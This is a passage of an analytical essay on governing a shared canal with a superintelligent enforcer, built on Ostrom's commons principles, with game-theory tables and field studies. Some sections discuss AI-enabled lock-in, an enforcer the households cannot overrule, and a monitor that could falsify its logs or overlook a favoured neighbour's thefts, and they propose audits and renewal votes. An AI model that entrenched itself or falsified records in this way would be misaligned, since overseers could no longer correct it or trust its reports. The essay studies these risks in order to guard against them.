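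The paper's evidence on this point comes largely from financial markets and epidemics, where people changed their behaviour in response to forecasts. Markets are an imperfect comparison because traders make money by exploiting any pattern a rival has found, which destroys the pattern, whereas households on a canal all lose if the canal fails. The paper also cites language models that cooperate poorly in repeated games, but these are far weaker than a superintelligence, so they reveal little about its limits.

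Trivedi and his co-authors also argue that people need to be able to contribute what they know, challenge decisions and demand reasons for them, and that an arrangement that bypasses them loses its legitimacy. This argument would apply even if prediction were perfect. It is partly practical, because people who regard an arrangement as illegitimate may resist it or withdraw, but a good enough model could predict that and count it among the arrangement's drawbacks. They also make the moral claim that people are entitled to take part whatever the forecast shows, though some philosophers reject it. They treat this entitlement as a limit on acceptable solutions, not as one consideration to weigh against others.

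The paper also points out that people's preferences change under the rules they live with. If a schedule makes vegetables impossible to grow, the next generation may never miss them, and everyone surveyed would then say they were satisfied. Even if this change is modelled, somebody must still decide whether to judge the schedule by what people want now or by what they will come to want under it.

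### How enforcement could preserve a rule indefinitely

People can abandon a rule without repealing it. Suppose the households once banned night irrigation because it damaged their rice, and have since switched to maize. The ditch-rider stops fining people for it, nobody complains, and after ten years the younger farmers don't know the ban exists. The ban has lapsed through disuse, which lawyers call desuetude. An enforcer that never overlooked a violation would keep fining people for night irrigation until the meeting repealed the ban.

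Repealing obsolete rules takes time. If the households have 100 rules and can review five at each yearly meeting, each rule comes up every 20 years. An obsolete rule that costs each of 20 households 2 a year would cost the group 800 before its review. The superintelligence could list the rules that produce fines without preventing harm, so that the households could review those first.

However, a rule that falls into disuse is not always a bad one. A guard may stop enforcing a rule that protects a widow at the tail of the canal because her neighbours find it inconvenient and she has no influence over him. Tireless enforcement would preserve her protection along with the pointless ban.

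Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could keep an institution faithful to its original values for millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but not necessarily superintelligence.

1. Store the values in an AI mind that can interpret them in new situations. A written constitution cannot answer questions about cases its drafters never imagined, but a copy of a mind that took part in the drafting could.
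2. Protect the stored copies against damage. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more out of three fail is about 0.03 per cent. Keeping the copies in different places protects them against a fire or an earthquake.
3. Stop the AI systems that do the work from drifting away from the values as they learn. The institution can restart an original copy and have it check their decisions.
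4. Prevent anyone from overthrowing the institution. This step assumes that it already has overwhelming military and economic power.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill applies the same argument to a constitution. He compares the third step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

Both works argue that lock-in is feasible but don't claim it is certain. Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about preserving the information than about keeping AI systems aligned with it. It is also unclear how much leadership turnover changes human institutions. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that without ageing the average dictator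 would have ruled only four years longer.

A small community could face lock-in even if the enforcer of its rules did not dominate the world. This could happen if the canal's twenty households could not overrule the enforcer and no higher authority would restrain it. The first three steps would then be enough to keep the ban on night irrigation in force after everyone who voted for it had died.

Lock-in can also start with a temporary advantage. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". On the canal, five households at the head might win a favourable schedule for ten years, spend the extra income on fields at the tail, and use the votes attached to those fields to renew the schedule. Each renewal would be lawful, and the other households would struggle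 to identify the vote at which they lost their last real chance to change the schedule.

### Why rules should not be too easy to change

Rules that change too easily cause a different problem by discouraging long-term investment. A household is considering whether to plant fruit trees that cost 100 now and will bring in 200 in five years if it keeps its water. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a new schedule will take the water away, the household has a 59 per cent chance of keeping it for all five years. The expected return is 118, so planting is worthwhile. If the yearly risk is 20 per cent, the chance falls to 33 per cent and the expected return to 66, so the household plants nothing. Both calculations ignore interest, which would make planting less attractive.

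A superintelligence could raise that risk by making the rules effortless to revise. Suppose three equal groups of farmers divide 30 hours of water by majority vote, and each group wants as much as it can get.

| Division of the 30 hours | Group A | Group B | Group C | Who votes to replace the division above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 | – |
| First change | 15 | 15 | 0 | A and B |
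| Second change | 20 | 0 | 10 | A and C |
| Third change | 0 | 10 | 20 | B and C |

A and B would then vote to go back to 15 hours each, and the cycle could continue forever. In practice, a sense of fairness and the trouble of calling a meeting and negotiating a new schedule usually stop it. If every farmer had an agent that could propose and negotiate a new schedule within seconds, the community would need another way to slow the cycle. It could fix the dates on which the schedule may change, or require more than a bare majority.

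In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described wondering why courts follow precedent when later judges ought to know more than earlier ones. He was persuaded by the argument that people cannot make contracts or plan their lives unless they can predict how the courts will rule. In his view, the law should provide a predictable setting in which people can improve their own lives, and does not have to make the world perfect.

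Rules can change and still be predictable. If a new schedule took effect only after five years' notice, the household with the trees could pick its fruit before the change. Five years is too long to wait during a drought, so a community might let emergency rules take effect at once, end them when the season ends, and compensate anyone who loses a long-term investment.

### Whether self-rule matters when a better ruler is available

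These difficulties may seem to favour letting a superintelligence make the rules, because it could revise them whenever there was good reason and otherwise leave them alone. Whether this would wrong the households depends partly on why self-rule matters.

The philosopher Richard Arneson gives an instrumental answer. Political power is power over other people, and he thinks nobody is entitled to a share of it unless giving them one produces good results. Democracy is therefore justified only where it works better than the alternatives. On this view, if a superintelligence would govern the canal better in the long run, counting everything that matters, the households would have no grounds for complaint about losing their vote.

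The philosopher David Estlund denies that knowing best gives anyone authority. A neighbour who knows more about diet than you do may be right about what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to order you to eat it. Estlund accepts that some people have better political judgement than others, but he argues that authority must rest on grounds that no reasonable point of view could reject, and that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

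A superintelligence could weaken part of this argument. After 20 years of accurate forecasts, it might be unreasonable to deny that the system understood water better than any farmer. But accurate forecasts would not show that it knew how much a family's orchard should count against its neighbours' beans, so that claim would be easier to dispute. Even if everybody accepted the system's judgement, Estlund's distinction would still apply, and the households could take its advice without owing it obedience.

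Estlund's view does not require a vote on everything. He thinks, for instance, that a flight attendant can have authority over passengers after a crash even if they refuse to accept it, because refusing would be wrong. A superintelligence might have similar authority over the gates during a flash flood. The same authority over next year's schedule would be much harder to defend, because there is time to ask the people who will live under it.

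Arneson's view gives the system more scope, but it also requires counting all the results, including any harm to the people it governs. Yudkowsky describes one such harm. An AI that aims for you to have $1 million predicts that you will earn $999,750 and gives you the missing $250. If it would have made up any shortfall, your work made no difference to the total, even though the AI gave you only $250.

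The same can happen to a harvest. Suppose a household's field yields 700 if the family tends it well and 300 otherwise.

| | Tends the field | Neglects the field |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 700 | 300 |
| Fixed help of 300 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Help that brings every harvest up to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A hard-working family ends up with 1,000 under either kind of help. Tending the field is still worth 400 to them with fixed help, but it is worth nothing with the guarantee, so under the guarantee they may stop doing it.

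As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposes a world with better background rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, without an AI that intervenes in individual cases. He writes that people pray to gods but not to gravity, because they know that gravity does not adapt to anyone's needs. For communities, this favours a deferring superintelligence that announces its limits in advance and does not rescue the households from every bad schedule they adopt. A reader commented that rules good enough to improve the world might be so complicated that people would still be living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky's proposal also leaves open who sets the background rules and whether people can change them, and if they cannot, the remedy is itself a form of lock-in.

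A more gradual harm is the loss of the ability to govern. *Self-Governance As Co-Production of Rules*, by the economist Vlad Tarko, traces this worry through Alexis de Tocqueville and Vincent Ostrom, a political scientist and Elinor Ostrom's husband and collaborator. Tarko writes that Tocqueville feared people's faith in solutions from a single ruler would eventually suffocate their energy as citizens. Vincent Ostrom thought he saw this beginning in the United States, as the national government took over work that associations and local governments had once done.

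Tarko thinks it is a mistake to picture a government as a firm and citizens as its customers. A factory's workers make things for other people and need a manager to watch them. The users of an irrigation system make rules for themselves, so they have a reason to care whether the rules are good. If a superintelligence supplied the rules as a finished service, the users would become customers. Elinor Ostrom made a related point in the title of an essay, calling citizens who understand and engage in collective action a "frequently overlooked precondition of democracy". Cole and McGinnis reprinted the essay in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*.

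Trivedi and his co-authors collect some evidence that people lose skills they hand over to machines. Habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and people with a spell-checker pay less attention to spelling. But these are individual skills, and none of the studies measured a group's ability to settle a dispute over water. Losing a skill is also often harmless, since someone who can't navigate without a phone is no worse off while the phone works.

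Self-government is a special case because the households rely on it to judge the superintelligence. If they no longer know how a schedule can go wrong, they can't tell whether the superintelligence is still serving them. They could also lose this knowledge quickly. If each member attends meetings for 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, then after the superintelligence had made every decision for 15 years, half the members would never have helped make one. After 30 years, none would have. A defender of the instrumental view should count this as a serious harm, although no one yet knows how large it would be.

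### Keeping the power to revise

Four safeguards could help a community keep control of its rules. They differ mainly in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Safeguard | If nobody acts | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rule lapses | Forgotten rules | People who gain from the lapse can refuse to renew |
| Scheduled vote | The rule continues | Rules that never reach the agenda | Members may approve everything without reading it |
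| Reversible trial | The old rule returns | Wrong forecasts | Some effects outlast the trial |
| Protected power to repeal | The rule continues | A faction or enforcer that wants to keep the rule | Members must notice the problem and organise |

An expiry date suits a prohibition such as the ban on night irrigation, because little harm follows if the ban lapses, but it is dangerous for the schedule itself. If the schedule lapsed and the five households at the head could take all the water they wanted, the other fifteen might each lose 40, so the five could demand up to 600 in total to renew it. The community can prevent this by agreeing in advance on a simple fallback, such as equal turns, that applies until they adopt something better.

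Reversible trials fit Ostrom's view of rules as experiments, but some effects of a trial cannot be reversed. A household can return to its old turn for water after a dry season, but an orchard that died in that season will not recover. A new concrete dam can hardly be tried out at all, because it is so difficult to remove. Before a trial begins, the households should therefore ask what losses would remain if they ended it after a year.

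The power to repeal is the most important of the four, because the others depend on it. A scheduled vote is useless if the enforcer can ignore the result. But a majority could also vote to give up the power, perhaps out of gratitude after 20 good years, and bind everyone who came after them. Protecting the power means barring present voters from giving it up, so that later voters can still make every other choice. Finnveden et al. suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. This would use lock-in technology to keep the rules open to change. It would also make any mistake in defining those sources, including a mistake about who may vote, very hard to correct.

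A reasonable combination would let ordinary operational rules continue by default, with a scheduled vote and a notice period before changes take effect. The superintelligence's authority to enforce the rules should expire every few years unless the households renew it. If they don't, they go back to guarding their own gates. They can do that only if they still know how, so they might run the canal themselves for one month each season. If a five-month season offers 100 chances to steal, that month would include about 20. If thieves took half of those chances and each theft caused a net loss of 27, each household would lose 13.50.

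Renewal votes would not prevent the gradual entrenchment that MacAskill describes if the enforcer also advised the voters on whether to renew it. The households could instead get that advice from another system or a neighbouring community, and count the votes by hand. Nobody has tested these arrangements on a superintelligence. The case for them rests on reasoning about incentives and on the assumption that the system obeys a vote to stop.

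Even with these safeguards, revision can become nominal, so that people follow the procedure but cannot change anything that matters. Warning signs include members drafting no proposals for years, or repeatedly asking for exceptions to a rule that nobody moves to amend. A repealed rule may soon return under a different name, or the households may hesitate to repeal one because they don't know what would happen next. The rules may also have grown too long for anyone to read. A comment under Yudkowsky's post proposes that one person should be able to read the whole law in a month, but for twenty households on a canal, an evening would be a better limit. A long period without changes does not prove that revision has become nominal, because a good rule may last for centuries.

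A community's contentment is poor evidence that its members can still change the rules. MacAskill warns that the subjects of a future dictatorship might sincerely support it because someone had designed them to. A canal community could become content without such design, since its children would grow up under the system's rules and might never hear of any others. The households could test themselves by choosing a rule that most of them mildly dislike and trying to replace it without the system's help. If they can't write a workable alternative, or if they vote for one and the gates stay on the old schedule, they no longer govern the canal.

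## Monitoring compliance

Households that keep control of their water schedule still need to know whether people are following it. Ostrom's fourth principle calls for monitors who watch both the resource and the people using it, and who either are users or answer to them. A superintelligence could watch more closely than any guard, but users would find it hard to tell whether it was doing the job properly.

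### How users made watching cheap

Ostrom found active monitoring in all the lasting commons she studied. Economists had expected users not to watch one another, since the watcher bears the whole burden and everyone shares the benefit. She concluded that watching must be less of a burden than economists had assumed, or benefit the watcher more.

The rules themselves reduced the work of monitoring. When farmers take fixed turns drawing water from a canal, the farmer whose turn is next can stop the current one from running late, and the current one can stop the next from starting early. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, take turns at fishing sites, so the person with the most to lose from cheating can easily see it.

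People who monitored were also rewarded. Guards on the Spanish canals kept part of the fines, and Japanese village detectives kept the sake they collected from offenders. A user who caught a rule-breaker gained standing. Because the other users kept watching too, the resource was still protected if one guard lapsed.

Ostrom argued that monitoring can also reassure the people who do it, a benefit that earlier theory had missed. Users keep a burdensome rule only while they believe that most others do, so a farmer who watches all night and catches nobody learns that he can safely keep complying. Ostrom called this behaviour "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term she borrowed from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers. People choose to comply, but they know that anyone caught breaking the rule will face a penalty.

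### An inspection game on the canal

A simple game shows how the cost of checking affects cheating. On each turn, a household decides whether to take extra water worth 30, and a monitor decides whether to check. Neither knows what the other will do. If caught, the household keeps the water but pays a fine of 60. The monitor pays 6 for each check and earns 30 for catching the household.

The household would cheat on every turn if the monitor never checked. If he always checked, it would never cheat, and he would soon stop spending 6 a turn on checks that caught nothing. In the only stable outcome, the household cheats on some turns and the monitor checks on some, at rates neither can gain by changing. When the household cheats on a fraction *c* of turns, a check earns the monitor 30*c* − 6 on average, which is zero when *c* is 20 per cent. When he checks a fraction *q* of turns, cheating earns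 the household 30 − 60*q* on average, which is zero when *q* is 50 per cent.

| Cost of a check | Reward for a catch | Turns on which households cheat | Turns the monitor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| 6 | 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 1% | 50% |

The cheating rate depends on the monitor's cost and reward because they determine how much cheating makes a check worthwhile. If a check cost only 0.3, cheating on 20 per cent of turns would make checking very profitable, so the monitor would check constantly until households cut their cheating to 1 per cent. The fine determines how often he has to check. At the current fine, he has to check half the turns, whatever a check costs. A fine of 120 would reduce that to a quarter, but at the original checking cost households would still cheat on 20 per cent of turns.

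Real monitors also miss some cheats. Suppose a check costs 6 and catches only 60 per cent of cheats. The average reward for checking a cheat falls to 18, so households cheat on a third of turns, and the monitor has to check 83 per cent of turns. If his checks catch fewer than half of the cheats, households cheat every time, because even if he checked every turn, they would lose less on average than the water is worth.

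Ostrom's point about information implies the opposite effect. If a neighbour values knowing whether others comply at 4 per check, his net cost is 2 and cheating falls to about 7 per cent. A neighbour who earns no reward but can stop a theft in time to avoid losing 3 himself would not check at a cost of 6, but at a cost of 0.3 he would check whenever cheating rose above 10 per cent. A superintelligence could therefore reduce cheating without punishing anyone itself, just by giving households measurements that lower the cost of checking.

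A superintelligence that enforces the rules could promise to check every turn. A human guard cannot make that promise credibly, because each check lowers his payoff by 6 and earns him nothing once people stop cheating. A system that loses nothing by checking and needs no reward could keep the promise, and then no household that weighed its gains against the fine would cheat.

Rewards for catching cheats motivated human guards, but they could give the system's operator a reason to let cheating continue. Suppose a company runs the system for free and keeps 30 for every catch. If it checks every turn, cheating stops and it earns nothing. If it announces that it will check only 49 per cent of turns, each household gains an average of 0.60 by cheating, so every household cheats and the company earns 14.70 per turn. The community should therefore not pay the operator by the catch.

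### What forest surveys and field trials found

The game assumes people who calculate exactly. Field evidence shows how watching works among people who don't, though always with human monitors.

Gibson, Williams and Ostrom analyzed data on 178 groups of forest users before publishing *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005). They compared groups that monitored and punished regularly with groups that did so only sporadically. The users themselves judged how their forest's condition had changed.

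| Groups | Good forest trend with regular enforcement | Good forest trend with sporadic enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Little cooperation in the forest | 16 of 26 | 19 of 60 |
| Much cooperation in the forest | 14 of 24 | 6 of 28 |
| No formal organisation | 5 of 12 | 11 of 67 |
| Formal organisation | 30 of 46 | 14 of 25 |

Regular enforcement was associated with better forests whether or not the group cooperated much in other ways. Among groups with meetings and officials, however, the difference in forest condition was small enough to be due to chance. About a fifth of the cases were official agencies, and the comparison did not separate them from local groups. It therefore provides evidence about whether monitoring and punishment matter, but hardly any about whether it matters whom the monitors answer to. Gibson and his co-authors also warned that they could not tell whether enforcement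 had improved the forests or the state of the forests had shaped the rules.

*Forest commons and local enforcement* (Chhatre and Agrawal, 2008) examined 152 forests in nine countries, allowing for forest size, number of users and other factors. Where people took much of their firewood from the forest, its estimated chance of regenerating was above 60 per cent with strong local enforcement and below 20 per cent with none. Enforcement also seemed to help more where users worked on the forest themselves. At a medium level of enforcement, the chance of regeneration was above 50 per cent if users had planted saplings or cleared debris, and about 25 per cent if they had not. A superintelligence could supply the enforcement, but nobody knows whether users would still do this work.

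Very large forests did worse in their data, probably because small groups struggle to watch them. A superintelligence would remove that limit.

Random assignment gives better evidence of cause. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues coordinated trials in six countries that introduced monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others (*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, 2021).

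| Country | Resource | Communities with new monitoring | Comparison communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | 60 | 50 |

At each site, the organisers trained local people and paid them to report on the resource for at least a year. They shared the findings with residents through posters, leaflets or meetings. Across the six trials, monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased users' satisfaction and knowledge, all by modest amounts. According to Purohit, who summarised the trials in a brief with the same title, the effects were largest where overuse was worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on people's willingness to protect the resource, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

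In five countries, at least 80 per cent of the communities kept monitoring in every quarter, but Brazil was the exception. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that communities were less likely to take up monitoring where it was difficult to coordinate leaders or residents. Purohit adds that the partner organisations had a weak local presence and that the instruments did not work everywhere. A superintelligence could take over most of the monitoring work.

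The Ugandan trial is less encouraging. In *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021), six paid villagers measured forest use along set paths each month and presented the results at a village meeting. Overall forest use did not fall measurably. Each village may have saved about 450 square metres of forest in the monitored area, but it lost an estimated 12,600 more in areas with little or no monitoring, including forest beside neighbouring villages. Eisenbarth et al. tentatively attribute at least part of this loss to villagers moving their cutting elsewhere for fear of punishment.

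The same could happen under a superintelligence that monitored only the canal. Households that could no longer take extra turns might drill wells and drain the groundwater that feeds their neighbours' springs, yet the system's reports would still make the canal look like a success. Monitoring a wider area would reveal the damage, but the households would then have to decide how much of their land and lives the system may observe.

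The Uganda trial also comes closest to testing the second part of the principle. In three-quarters of the villages, people had already been checking the forest at least weekly, but most of them were outsiders who did not answer to the village. Adding local monitors did not reduce overall use. The outsiders still imposed most formal punishments and the trial lasted only a year, so this result doesn't refute Ostrom. But it suggests that local monitors may achieve little if they control neither the penalties nor the area people can move to.

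Like the earlier field studies, the six trials cannot show what happens when monitoring becomes continuous and nearly complete.

### What remains when watching costs nothing

If monitoring takes no money or effort, the community no longer needs to reward guards, keep them awake or arrange turns so that somebody is there to see a theft.

Some of the reasons for making guards accountable also no longer apply when a superintelligence does the monitoring. When a severe drought struck the Japanese village of Shiwa, the guards were as tempted as everyone else to break the dikes for water, so all the adult men patrolled together every night and watched one another. A superintelligence that works as intended would not face this temptation, because it has no rice field to water.

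People would still need assurance that others are complying, and a correct measurement reassures them only if they believe it. Suppose a household will follow the schedule as long as it expects others to do so on at least 90 per cent of turns. The system reports 99 per cent. The household thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the report is right, and would otherwise guess 50 per cent. It therefore expects 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 50, or 89.2 per cent, and stops complying even though the report is true. It would have to be about 82 per cent sure of the report to keep complying.

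A farmer standing at the gate sees the water stop, but information from others can fail to arrive. In the Ugandan villages with new monitors, 68 per cent of the people surveyed said they had received information about forest use through any channel, despite monthly meetings and a poster designed for people who read little. A superintelligence could send every household a message, but people may soon stop reading messages that arrive every day.

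Households would still need assurance if the gates were locked. A household whose water ran short would wonder whether its neighbour's lock worked as well as its own.

### Checking the monitor

A more capable monitor is harder to hold accountable. Users could judge a ditch-rider because they knew the canal as well as he did and could catch him asleep. A household that sees only a superintelligence's own reports cannot tell whether it is monitoring honestly or overlooking a favoured neighbour's violations.

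Households can check a sample of the system's work. Suppose the system records 2,000 gate openings in a season, and 20 of the entries are false. If the households compare 100 randomly chosen entries with their own evidence, they have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. For a 90 per cent chance, they need to compare about 220.

The evidence has to be independent of the system. If a person walks to the gate to check, the system detects her approach and can record that turn correctly, even if it falsifies others. The households could instead fit each gate with a mechanical counter that stamps the time and amount on paper. After the system published its log, the households would draw lots to choose which stamps to compare with it. This would catch many false entries, but not a mistake about what to measure, such as ignoring the wells.

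Some fishing fleets already have cameras on their vessels, and people on shore compare part of the footage with the skipper's record of the catch. Fishers have objected to the cost, to living and working on camera, and to not knowing who may use the footage later. People who understand fishing can judge what the footage shows, but a superintelligence's records might be too extensive or complicated for anyone to judge.

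If the system published its whole log, each household could check its own entries, and twenty households could together check every gate. They would notice false accusations or records of water they never received, but would be much less likely to report their own thefts that the system had missed. The farmer next in line might notice the shortage, but only if the log showed when the water should have reached him. A public log would also let anyone see when a family was away or too ill to irrigate. The system could instead publish the total taken and the number of breaches for everyone, and show each household the details of its own turns and of any turn that affected its supply.

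Households may also want some things to go unrecorded. In the Japanese village of Yamanaka during the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone broke the rules on cutting wood. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet, out of sympathy and because they thought the trouble would pass. The offenders took only what they desperately needed, and the commons survived. A complete record of offenders would have made it harder for the village to ignore the violations.

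A laboratory experiment offers slight support for giving users some choice. In *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior*, Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues (2020) compared one mandatory and two voluntary ways of sharing information in a commons game. They found that one of the voluntary ways could lead people to take less on average than the mandatory one. But the result concerns what players disclosed to one another, not what an enforcer recorded about them.

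A majority that controls the record can hide its own thefts. If twelve households at the head of the canal voted to stop measuring their gates, the other eight could not prove why their water was short. The community could let the majority decide how long to keep names in the record and who may see them, but give every household the right to have its own supply measured and to compare it with the total entering the canal. The eight would then know how much water was missing, even if they could not learn from the record who had taken it.

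Sampled checks against paper stamps should be the minimum, because the other two arrangements depend on an accurate log. The checks are useful only if the households can act on the results. When the stamps and the log disagree, somebody other than the system has to investigate, and the households need to be able to suspend its power to fine until they have an explanation. They could practise checking the log during the month each season when they run the canal themselves, by comparing their own count of breaches with the system's. A lower human count is no cause for alarm, since a person watching twenty gates at night will miss some breaches, but a theft that several neighbours saw and the log does not show is a good reason to stop trusting the log.

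## Setting penalties for rule-breaking

Once the record shows that a household opened its gate out of turn, the community has to decide the penalty. Ostrom's fifth principle is to use graduated sanctions, which start small. The communities she studied relied on guards who could miss a theft or blame the wrong person. A superintelligence would rarely make either mistake, so it might seem able to impose the full penalty from the start.

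### Fines of a few pennies

The best figures on actual fines come from Castellón, the Spanish irrigation community whose guards charged a few pennies. Its surviving books list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Ostrom drew on the historian Thomas Glick's analysis of them. About 42 per cent of the fines were for trying to get water illegally, or roughly 200 a year. About 1,000 households irrigated, and each had about 25 chances a year to take water out of turn, so recorded theft was about 200 in 25,000 chances, or 0.8 per cent. If the guards caught only one theft in four, the true rate was still only about 3 per cent.

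Ostrom found that fines in long-lasting commons were rarely more than a small fraction of what a rule-breaker could gain, yet most people kept the rules. In a dry season, stolen water could save a farmer's whole crop, so such a small fine could not have deterred theft by itself, even if the guards had caught every thief. Something else must have kept most farmers honest, and better detection by a superintelligence would not necessarily replace it.

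Ostrom argues that people keep a rule as long as most others do, and that everyone knows a good neighbour may break it in desperation. When a guard catches someone, the theft stops, the other users hear about it, and the offender's reputation suffers, so a small fine is enough of a reminder. A guard who is also a user may want the same understanding one day. A heavy fine on a farmer who normally complies could leave him resentful and less willing to comply.

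The books recording fines fit this account. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appeared only once. That doesn't prove that a small fine reformed them, since they may have had no further reason to steal or may have stolen again without being caught. Of those who reoffended, 12 per cent committed more than five offences. In 1486, one man accused others of theft five times and was accused 13 times himself. Ten of those 18 accusations were between members of the same two families.

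Communities could also impose heavier penalties. In the Japanese villages, a detective could settle an occasional offence quietly for some sake. The village still kept the illegal harvest, and the offender had to pay to get his tools and horse back. Fines rose steeply for serious offences and for people who were slow to make amends. The village could ostracise an offender or, in the end, banish him.

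Confiscating the harvest takes away the gain, so the fine can be small. On the canal, a household that stole a turn worth 30 could forfeit its next turn and pay a fine of 5. It would end up about 5 worse off than if it had waited, provided the two turns were equally valuable.

### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of fines in 1968, in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that offenders weigh their gain against the penalty they expect. If guards catch one theft in ten, a household expects to pay a tenth of the fine on average, so deterring a theft worth 30 takes a fine of more than 300. If the enforcer catches every theft, a fine above 30 is enough.

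Catching people is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so Becker's reasoning implies high fines and few guards, but Castellón did the opposite. Its guards imposed more than one fine a day, and about a third of the farmers encountered a guard in any year.

Becker wanted penalties to deter only those offences that harm others more than they benefit the offender. On the canal, that harm is 57, so the expected fine should also be 57. The fine itself must then be 57 if guards catch every theft, or 570 if they catch one in ten. If ten households each took an extra turn, they would pay 570 in total on average in either case, but with poor detection one household would pay it all.

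Detecting every theft also helps deter households that can't pay large fines. Suppose a family could pay 200 at most. If guards catch one theft in ten, the family's expected fine is at most 20, so no fine will deter it from a theft worth 30. If every theft is detected, a fine of 31 is enough. A superintelligence could therefore make heavy fines unnecessary, which would benefit even a community that doesn't know Ostrom's principles.

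### Reasons for starting small

A fine of 31 is still about six times a first fine of 5. Whether the community should keep the smaller fine depends on what that fine was meant to do.

One reason is that the accusation may be wrong. Suppose the households take 1,000 turns and nobody cheats. The table shows the total that innocent households pay, assuming that no household is falsely accused twice.

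| False alarms | Turns wrongly reported | Flat fine of 300 | Flat fine of 31 | First fine of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3,000 | 310 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 30 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

When the detector is poor, starting with a small fine protects innocent households. With a detector a hundred times better, even a fine of 300 would cost them less on average than the small fine did before, so mistakes about what happened at the gate would hardly matter. But a meter only measures water, so the system could still fine a household whose neighbour had given up his turn in a conversation it did not record.

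More data can inform a judgement about hardship but can't replace it. Sensors could confirm that a family's beans were dying when it took the water, but the households would still have to decide whether that excuses the family, and whether their answer changes if the beans were dying because the family had planted them too late.

A small first fine is also fair to people who did not know the rule, such as a newcomer or someone who missed the meeting where the schedule changed. A superintelligence could prevent nearly all such cases. For example, it could turn on a red light at the gate whenever it was somebody else's turn, and a person who opened the gate anyway could hardly claim not to have known.

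A further reason is to keep the offender in the group. A household that resents its fine may stop coming to work on the canal. If it owes eight days of work a year, each worth 10, the others lose 80 a year, about three times the 27 they lost from the theft. A household can resent a correct accusation as much as a false one.

Finally, the offender and everyone who heard about a small fine learned from it that somebody was watching. If everyone knows a system is watching, a message that it had noticed the extra turn would serve the same purpose.

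When a superintelligence enforces the rules, the main reasons to keep first penalties small are to allow for hardship and to keep people in the group. The households would have to write this leniency into their rules, because a superintelligence has no crop to lose and so would have no personal reason to be lenient. A ditch-rider with his own field has such a reason, because he knows he may be the one who needs water next year.

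### When a small first fine works

Small first fines can make rule-breaking profitable. If the first fine is 5 and detection is certain, a household can break the rules to take a turn worth 30 and pay only 5. If all twenty households do so once a season, the group loses 540.

Escalation makes this less tempting, because a household that uses up its leniency now will not have it later. Suppose the second fine is 40, and a household thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will have to take an extra turn in an emergency later in the season. If it steals now, it pays a fine of 5 and raises the fine it expects in the emergency by 0.8 × (40 − 5), or 28. The total of 33 is more than the 30 it would gain, so it waits. If the chance of an emergency is only 50 per cent, the total is 22.50, and it steals.

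Whether the community should accept some lightly punished thefts depends on who its members are. *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous* (Iwasa and Lee, 2013) uses a mathematical model to reach the conclusion in its title. An invented example from the canal shows one way such differences can matter. Suppose 18 households each open a gate at the wrong time once a season by accident, two households would steal whenever they stood to gain, and detection is certain.

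| | Flat fine of 40 | Fine of 5, then 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for the 18 accidents | 720 | 90 |
| Deliberate thefts | 0 | 2 |
| Group's loss from those thefts | 0 | 54 |

The rising fine saves the careful households 630 and lets through two thefts that cost the group 54. If all twenty households were thieves, it would let through twenty thefts and spare nobody an undeserved fine, while a community of twenty careful households could manage with reminders. Starting with a small fine is therefore most useful when an enforcer faces both kinds of people and cannot tell them apart at the first offence. A superintelligence might be able to tell them apart, but giving everyone the same small first fine avoids punishing people for what it believes about their characters.

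In an experiment with people, graduated sanctions also did better than strict ones in the long term. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) had players share a resource and let them punish one another. The graduated sanctions depended on how often a player had already broken the rules. It may also matter who chose the rules. In *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate* (DeCaro, Janssen and Lee), which studied 40 groups, cooperation was strongest where players had voted on the rules and could enforce them. The players did the punishing in both studies, so neither shows how people respond to a tireless outside enforcer such as a superintelligence.

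### An AI system that forgave quickly

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, a team based largely at Google DeepMind, ran the closest experiment to an AI enforcer in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025). An AI system divided a shared resource among four human players. The pool began with 200 units, which was also its maximum. In each round, the system offered some of the pool to each player, who decided how much to return and kept the rest as earnings. Whatever the players returned grew by 40 per cent and went back into the pool. The pool could last indefinitely if everyone kept no more than about 29 per cent of each offer, but a player who kept more earned more at the others' expense.

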